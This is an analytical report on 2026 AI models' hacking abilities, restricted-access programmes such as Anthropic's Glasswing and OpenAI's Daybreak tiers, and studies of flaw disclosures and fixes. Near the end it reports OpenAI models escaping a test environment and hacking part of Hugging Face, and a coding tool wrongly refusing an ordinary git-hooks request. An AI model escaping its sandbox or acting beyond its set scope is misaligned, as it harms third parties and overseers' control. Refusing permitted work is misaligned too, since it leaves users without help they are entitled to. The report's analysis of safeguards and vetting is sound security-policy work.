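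On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers of access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access tier.

### How long the head start lasted

At the launch, Anthropic estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios. In June it predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

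The launch forecast proved wrong within about three weeks. On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and had done better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones 3 times, but with so few attempts the difference is too small to rank the models. Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

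OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version, so not every attacker gained an equivalent of Mythos. But from then on, defenders' lead depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards and vetting worked, which Anthropic could not control.

In July, CAISI (2026) noted in a joint assessment with AISI that four publicly released closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, had completed The Last Ones. The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had by then overtaken even Mythos 5 on this test.

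Open-weight models matter more for defenders' head start because their developers can't enforce safeguards. The joint assessment covered one such model, Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 100 days after Glasswing's launch, with the weights due by July 27. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

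| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Completed The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 (launch) | Mythos Preview | About 50 selected organisations | 3 of 10 attempts; newer version 6 of 10 |
| April 30 (test result) | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards; vetted defenders, with fewer | 2 of 10; later test 3 of 10 |
| July 16 (release) | Kimi K3 | The public; weights due by July 27 | 1 of 10 |
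| By July 23 (test results) | Four closed-weight models | The public, with safeguards | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's single success makes it look closer to Mythos Preview than it was. On average it reached step 17, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. It was further behind at building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

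It is harder to establish how long attackers had to wait for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the usual lag between frontier and open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and puts the lag at six to seven months for a newer open-weight model.

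Counting from April 7, a lag of four to seven months would end between early August and early November 2026. This is an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. But it fits the forecast of the security expert Alex Stamos, who told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

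The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September and partly attributed it to attackers' use of cheap, capable open models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But those attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so the rise doesn't show that they had a model as good as Mythos Preview.

### The December tests

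By then the best closed models had moved well beyond the model Anthropic had restricted in April. AISI had spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

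Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

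The test was still easier for the models than a real attack would be. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra an advantage.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, within days of AISI's tests, so defenders had little time with it before the public did. Their advantage over attackers came mostly from the safeguards on the public version. OpenAI had trained the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. If an attacker gets past such safeguards, defenders will not have had an earlier period of restricted access in which to prepare.

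## What Glasswing changed: disclosures, fixes and attacks

The best evidence on how defenders used their early access comes from Mosk, who compared the public record of software flaws before and after Glasswing's launch. Firms with access published more than twice as many flaws as expected from the trend at firms without access. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and attackers do not seem to have exploited the extra flaws. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself, but maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws it reported to them.

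### How Mosk measured the effect

Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. For each flaw, Mosk identified the firm whose product contained it, the finder if any source named one, and the date of the first public evidence that attackers had used it.

Thirteen firms count as having access: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Publicly available AI models also improved in 2026, so comparing these firms only with their own past would be misleading. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at firms without access from the change at firms with access over the same months and treats the remainder as the effect of access. This works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without access.

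The 267 firms without access are all Chinese and include Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models, so these firms, unlike some Western ones, could not join the programme later.

The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, about six months on either side of the launch. The average Glasswing firm went from 29 published flaws a month to 116, almost four times as many. The Chinese firms together went from 157 to 193, or 1.23 times as many. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a relative increase of about 3.2 times.

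That figure mostly reflects Microsoft and Google, which publish far more flaws than the other partners. Mosk's main estimate uses logarithms, so that a doubling at a smaller firm counts about as much as a doubling at Microsoft. The estimate is 0.784, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power turns it back into a ratio:

*e*^0.784 ≈ 2.19

Access therefore went with a rise of about 120%, or some 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

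High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their expected number. Flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account or the victim's help roughly doubled. Other kinds of flaw rose at least as much as memory errors, which AI models are especially good at finding because a crash confirms them.

The firms also don't seem to have been clearing a backlog. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. Mosk also cites an Epoch AI count that found a similar jump in serious flaws at 21 large technology firms.

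### Who found the extra flaws

The Glasswing firms' own security teams went from about 4 credited finds per firm each month to 32. This eightfold rise is the most direct sign that the model was finding flaws. But credited finds by outsiders rose from 18 to 54, which added more to the total. (For the remaining flaws, Mosk could not identify a finder.)

Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so access cannot directly explain the flaws they found. However, the public models they could use had improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Mosk's comparison removes the effect of this improvement only if public models helped independent researchers equally with Chinese products, where flaws credited to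 them rose by just 26%. Some of the 120% rise therefore probably has causes other than access. But flaws that one partner found in another partner's product would also count as outside finds, and partners could have found some of those with Mythos Preview.

A second result seems to contradict the rise in outside finds. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than would be expected from researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Searching elsewhere probably paid better, because researchers often earn a bounty for each valid flaw they report and the Glasswing firms were now finding more of the flaws themselves.

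Outside finds rose even though specialists moved away, because most of the increase came from other people. Flaws found only by newcomers, meaning people with no credited finds in 2024, quadrupled. The specialists who moved away had never found many flaws each. The 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on Glasswing code each now found about one fewer flaw there every two years, or roughly 40 fewer a month in total, while outside finds at the thirteen firms rose by about 470 a month.

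If the specialists moved to other software because of Glasswing, software that the partners never scanned also benefited. But the specialists' finds in Glasswing code were already falling gradually during 2025, so some of the decline may be unrelated to the launch.

### Did fixes slow down?

More reports of flaws could have overwhelmed the engineers who write patches. Mosk looked for this in records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. The programme records when it reported each flaw and publishes the flaw once a fix is out. Glasswing firms did not slow down in fixing these flaws relative to other firms, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

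The groups that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for flaws in Glasswing firms' software. The security teams at these groups had no access to the model.

Both measures leave out unfixed flaws, and there may be many of them. Anthropic announced in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. The first figure covers about 50 partners and the second only 13 firms, but Mosk notes that the partners had not yet disclosed most of the flaws they had found. The pace of fixes may already have been limiting how many they could publish.

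Even prompt fixes create work for users. The number of flaws Microsoft published each month rose from about 100 before the launch to 592 from June to September. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. Because firms often bundle patches into a single update, each update changes more code and could break more things, though administrators don't have five times as many updates to install.

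### What attackers did

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting at publication (zero-days) fell by about 70%.

These declines are in the share of flaws that attackers exploited, and Mosk found no change in the number. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before the launch, that was 1.9% of the roughly 340 flaws they published each month. If the total rises by two thirds to about 570 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1% but users are no safer.

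Firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody has caught an attack. A flaw that a firm finds by scanning its own code has usually not been used in one, so adding many such flaws would also lower the zero-day share almost automatically.

The number of zero-days would have to fall to show that defenders had found flaws before attackers did. It hasn't fallen, but six months may be too short to tell. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in those six months. The Glasswing firms also publish only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect.

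The extra disclosures did not seem to help attackers. Mosk found no sign of the harm that the exposure model above predicts when fixes are installed slowly, even though the extra flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones. A standard scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. This may be because attackers have limited time and keep choosing only the most profitable flaws. If AI gives them more capacity, they may start using the rest.

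The exploitation figures are uncertain because such attacks are rare. In the main comparison, attackers exploited 59 flaws in Glasswing products and eight in Chinese products within three months of publication. Attacks on Chinese products also take longer to detect, and the first evidence appears a median of 175 days after publication. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive. The data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

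### How well the comparison holds up

Anthropic chose large producers of widely used software as its partners, and such firms might have gained more than others from any new AI tool. Mosk found that the partners' disclosures did not diverge from those of Chinese firms before the partners got access, and that a test using a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect.

These checks cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 caused part of the rise. Anthropic released that model to the public in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk allows for this release, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%. This adjustment probably corrects too much, because it attributes March's rise to Opus 4.6, although launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

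Chinese disclosure rules could also bias the result. Since 2021, firms in China have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and the rules restrict sharing details abroad. A constant difference does not bias the result, but a change in the rules in April 2026 would. If China had started suppressing disclosures then, its firms would have published fewer flaws and researchers would have turned to issuers abroad. Instead, the number of flaws published by the Chinese firms themselves rose from 46 a month to 62, and the share published through independent issuers stayed at just over 60%. Flaws that China kept entirely secret would not appear in any public data.

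Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Intel, Adobe and Oracle. These firms are closer in size to the Glasswing firms and could use the same public AI models. In this comparison, the rise shrinks to about 40% and is only weakly statistically significant.

One reason is that this comparison has to stop in May, before Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations and the largest increases in disclosures occurred. Some of the 26 firms may also have had the model, since Anthropic never named the 40 or more additional organisations it admitted at the launch. In its May update, Anthropic mentioned Oracle alongside two launch partners and said Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. If Oracle had access, this comparison understates the effect.

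Access to Mythos Preview probably raised disclosures, but by less than the headline 120%. The study tracks when software makers release fixes, but not whether hospitals or water utilities install them.

### Anthropic's own counts

Anthropic also surveyed its partners. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, including more than 33,000 rated high or critical. The survey covers only some of the partners, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so it can't show what share of the 129,000 has been fixed.

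Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software is separate. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) puts it at 5,500 additional flaws between April and October. Anthropic (2026) tracks these flaws on a public dashboard, which showed the following on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models, before any check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
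| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, double the share on May 22. By that date, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to dashboard figures quoted in a May post on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026). The number of reported flaws without a patch has since tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

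Checking is the first bottleneck, since outside firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. On October 8 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the code of open-source projects that join. Maintainers can ask for unchecked findings. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside review. This gets reports out faster, but leaves unpaid volunteers at some projects to sort real flaws from false ones.

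The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests how much sorting this can take. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity.

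The dashboard gives a much better figure, but only for the findings that outside firms reviewed. Of those, 94.2% were confirmed as real, including bugs that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers don't plan to fix.

Maintainers also rate fewer flaws as serious than the model does. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, the ratings of Anthropic's contractors had matched the model's far more often. Since October 26, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because it was getting so many from all sources. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

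### VulnCheck's criticism

The security firm VulnCheck has reviewed Anthropic's results several times. The researcher Patrick Garrity calls them "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Garrity worked from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists the findings the company has reported or plans to report. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, the ledger has 5,276 entries, according to Poireault. Of these, 217 are marked fixed, 4,866 are with maintainers, and Anthropic has yet to report 193. Between early September and early November, the total number of candidates grew by almost 12,000, while the ledger gained just 15 fixes.

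The ledger understates progress. Cornelißen compared it with the dashboard and found that its 217 fixes are among the dashboard's 629 patched flaws. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, which probably explains why the ledger lags.

Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so most of the rise reflects poor sorting at Anthropic. Garrity also cites the rise to argue that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, but Anthropic counts findings that match an already known flaw as "withdrawn". That category grew from 245 to 419 and also includes other kinds of retraction.

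The main criticism survives these corrections, because even by Anthropic's count about seven in eight reported flaws have no patch.

VulnCheck has also tracked whether attackers use the flaws that Anthropic or its partners found. Todd reports that by September attackers had exploited two of 300, one in the publishing program Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto. By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and attackers had still exploited only two. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

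But attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed the exploitation of 14 out of 1,061 flaws that AI had found, which is roughly the rate for flaws in general. A successful programme would also produce a low rate, because defenders would fix flaws before attackers could use them. The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether defenders fixed the unexploited flaws in time or attackers never wanted to use them.

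### Why these counts can't be combined

VulnCheck's 217 fixes and the survey's 129,000 flaws can't be used to calculate a fix rate, because the fixes are for flaws that Anthropic found in open-source projects, while the 129,000 are flaws that partners found. Dividing one by the other gives fewer than two per thousand, but that is not the share of flaws that defenders have fixed. Microsoft, for example, could have patched every flaw it found in Windows, and none of those patches would be among the 217.

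Mosk's figures count only published CVEs, so they don't fill the gap. JPMorganChase, one of the launch partners, had none in the whole period. Any flaws the bank found in its internal software, or that partners caught before releasing a product, could appear in Anthropic's survey but not in Mosk's data. Mosk's data also include flaws that outsiders found without Mythos Preview, which the survey leaves out.

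Even the counts of Anthropic's own scanning produce very different fix rates:

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% | Fixes shown in the ledger, as a share of all candidates, most of them unchecked |
| 217 ÷ 5,276 | 4% | Fixes shown in the ledger, as a share of its remaining entries |
| 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12% | Known patches, as a share of reports to maintainers |

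The last measure is the most useful, but it counts a report sent in late October as unfixed on November 2, even though its maintainer had little time to patch it. A fairer measure would be how many of the reports sent in one month had a patch 90 days later.

The counts suggest that the gap between finding and fixing flaws is wider in open-source software than at large firms. A firm that scans its own product decides how much to scan and can assign engineers to the results. An open-source maintainer may receive dozens of reports from Anthropic, on top of those from other people using AI models. But the partners haven't published how many of their 129,000 flaws remain unfixed, so their backlog could also be large.

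## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide who counts as a defender

Anthropic picked Glasswing's partners itself, but that approach can't work for the thousands of hospitals, utilities, software maintainers and consultants who also defend systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run programmes that take applications. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and the developer then relaxes the safeguards that would otherwise block that work. OpenAI started from the position that almost any verified defender should get in, and Anthropic started with a short list of partners, but their rules have since become quite similar.

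### Why OpenAI verifies users

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary request, "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be about to patch the code, or may have copied it from a company they plan to attack. A filter that checks only the request has to treat both users the same way.

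Filtering security requests is hard on legitimate users when few requests are malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that the public sends 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others will block 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If vetting cuts the malicious share to one in 100,000, the same filter blocks about 2,100 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Relaxing the filter for vetted users then lets many more legitimate requests through with little loss of safety. But if attackers pass the vetting as easily as defenders do, the malicious share stays the same, and relaxing the filter mainly removes an obstacle for attackers.

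In OpenAI's February pilot, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and security teams could ask for more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI still banned everyone from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorisation.

On April 14, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced that it would expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who provided further evidence that they were defenders could apply for higher tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. It could also reverse-engineer compiled programs, working out what they do without the source code.

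OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for wide access. OpenAI did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted clear criteria that it could increasingly check automatically. It had argued in February that other developers would soon make many capable models widely available, some with open weights. If so, keeping a model from legitimate defenders would do little to stop attackers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a move from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

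The first participants OpenAI named were mostly large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17. Eight are banks or asset managers, and none is a hospital or utility. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI had set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work, and the first recipients were four security companies.

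### OpenAI's rules for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI followed GPT-5.4-Cyber with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7, which it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

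Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking patches. Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1 to meet these requirements. Organisations apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security skills and the work they want to do.

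Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply. What each tier provides depends on the model, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
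| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval makes no difference on the GPT-6.2 models. A verified individual, who can't apply for Red, gets the same refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra as somebody who never applied, so individuals can use OpenAI's programme only with older or less capable models. This differs greatly from the argument OpenAI made in April. The likely reason is that GPT-6.2 Astra is so capable. With its safeguards off, it broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run.

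OpenAI's criteria have also become less objective. It now considers each applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which is much harder to check than a passport and probably favours organisations that are already well known. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

Approved access stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also turn it on before making a request. An employee's everyday work therefore keeps the standard safeguards, which limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen account.

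GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on November 5, has the tightest rules. OpenAI requires stronger account security from its users, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the GPT-6 work found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and produced exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

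OpenAI also monitors the model itself for rule-breaking, because vetting the user doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within its instructions. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told reporters that customers worried the same thing could happen when they tested their own companies. *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that one of the model's main improvements is its ability to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

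### Anthropic's three tiers

Before October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level that gave vetted professionals reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. Anthropic has since replaced it with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company's public models still block most cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so approved applicants mainly gain weaker safeguards.

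Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
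| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
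| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None |

Applicants for Defense Access need little more than proof of identity and a description of their security work. From December 15, they must also use phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived access keys, which are passwords that let a program use the model.

Red Team Access requires evidence of skill. A testing firm can show a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation in its own name. A smaller firm that has neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent client reference, contract or test report. A company's own red team, the employees who attack its systems to test them, must prove that the company has a serious security programme, such as a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least 12 months. The team must also confirm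 that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators.

Organisations vouch for most of the security controls themselves, but Anthropic enforces some through software. If a customer on its developer platform exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, every workspace loses access until the customer removes the extra users. Administrators count towards the limit.

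In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It doesn't explain how these bans apply to a tester who crashes a copy of a control system to see whether an attacker could crash the real one.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Reuters reports that the two vet each member together. Existing Glasswing members did not need new approval for the current models. The government can help by confirming who operates critical systems and by warning about applicants with ties to hostile states. But its intelligence agencies may prefer some foreign systems to stay vulnerable, which could influence its advice on foreign applicants. Anthropic's rules for applicants don't specify which agency is involved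 or who makes the final decision if it and Anthropic disagree.

Monitoring matters even in the lowest tier. Suppose the safeguards on Defense Access stopped 90% of attempts to make the model carry out an attack (an invented figure). Somebody who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting past them at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts were independent and Anthropic didn't step in after the first few. Red Team Access permits exploit development, so for that work Anthropic has to rely mainly on vetting and monitoring to stop malicious users.

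### Sharing findings without the model

A developer can avoid much of the vetting by giving defenders only the model's outputs. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far fewer opportunities to do so.

Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning service, works this way. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to it in August. With each suggested fix, the service rates the flaw's severity and the model's confidence in the finding, and a person must approve every patch.

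Anthropic's rules for the Cyber Verification Program distinguish three ways for a company to use the models on its customers' behalf:

- In a managed service, the company's employees use the model and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, the customer uses a tool but can't give the model instructions or see its raw output.
- In an unconstrained product, the customer can do at least one of those things.

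Each service or product needs its own approval. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and for constrained products with defensive uses, but not yet for unconstrained products.

This could suit organisations without security specialists, but the outputs also carry some risk. An attacker can learn where to look from a list of unpatched flaws, and can learn more from a suggested fix. Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, but anyone can download an open-source program and submit it, so the service has to detect customers who scan other people's software for malicious purposes.

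Defenders also lose some of the model's usefulness, because they can't ask it to examine an unusual setup in more detail or to supply a working exploit like the one that ended the debate over PHP's memory fault.

### Four tests of a defender

The two companies' rules combine four easily confused tests: who an applicant is (identity), whether they do security work (occupation), whether they have permission to examine a particular system (authority), and what they do with the model (conduct). Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others, since a criminal can have a genuine passport and a professional tester can attack a company that never hired them.

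A freelance bug hunter can easily prove their identity, and both companies accept independent researchers. Their occupation is harder to judge without an employer, but past credits for reported flaws are good evidence. Their authority to test depends on the target. A company's bug bounty rules may allow tests on its website but not on its suppliers' systems. A researcher who studies a copy of PHP on their own computer needs nobody's permission, but an exploit for it would also work on other people's servers, so authority over a machine is a poor guide to danger when the software is widely used.

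As an individual, the bug hunter can get only Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, but Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access. This is a problem because maintainers often want a working exploit as proof. The bug hunter might be able to avoid this limit by setting up a company, which could cite a CVE credit in its own name. The company would still have to meet the security requirements, and Anthropic might reject it.

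Good character doesn't prevent accidents either. Calif would presumably have passed all four tests, and it was among the first four companies to receive OpenAI's credits, but it later published its PHP exploit video by mistake.

**A one-person security team at a water utility** has the strongest claim to be a defender. The utility can prove its identity with its business registration, and Anthropic invites infrastructure operators to apply for Defense Access. The utility's authority to test is mostly clear because it runs its own systems, although its contracts may restrict tests on a supplier's equipment.

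The utility would find Red Team Access much harder to get, since Anthropic asks for details of the testing team and evidence of its skills. A utility that relies on outside testers is supposed to have the testing firm apply instead. Even Defense Access could be awkward, because approval on Anthropic's Team plan applies to every user. The utility couldn't limit it to its security specialist without choosing a different plan. None of the four tests covers whether one person has time to deal with the findings. If the utility can afford a managed service, that may help it more than direct access to a model.

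A penetration-testing firm easily qualifies by occupation, but the systems it is authorised to test change with every contract. Anthropic therefore requires two approvals, one for the firm's tier and another for its client work, usually as a managed service. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but not to extend access to their customers. It directs companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

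Neither developer can easily confirm that a testing firm's client owns everything the firm will attack. A client might list an internet address that belongs to its cloud provider, or a criminal might invent the client. Checking a signed authorisation before each test would slow urgent work and require the developer to handle thousands of confidential contracts. Both companies instead rely largely on the tester's assurance and on monitoring afterwards.

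**An intelligence agency that both defends and attacks** can easily prove its identity, but that doesn't show which kind of work it will use a model for. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, which also spies on foreign systems. Such an agency may also have legal authority from its own government to break into a system whose owner would never consent, so a developer has to decide whether to accept the government's permission or require the owner's.

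If the only test is whether a system's owner consents, the agency could use a model on government networks but not against foreign targets. The developer would struggle to enforce this limit, since the agency could find a flaw during defensive work and keep it for an attack. The agency is also unlikely to let a private company's staff read its requests, so the developer would find it hard to judge the agency by its conduct.

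Anthropic lets government red teams apply for Red Team Access, and OpenAI has a separate application route for governments. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic wrote that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. It also considered whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over access. The current version doesn't list these reasons, so applicants can't tell whether Anthropic still applies them.

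Authority is the most relevant of the four tests for work on a live system, because it distinguishes a penetration test from a crime, but it is also the hardest for developers to check. Identity is much easier to verify, but verifying it mainly makes it possible to hold someone responsible after misuse. That only helps if the developer notices the misuse, so both programmes depend heavily on monitoring conduct.

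### Wrongful refusals

A safeguard can also block work that its developer intends to allow. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being refused by Anthropic's coding tool in April after asking it to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something such as saving a change. One case doesn't show how common the problem is, but both companies acknowledge it.

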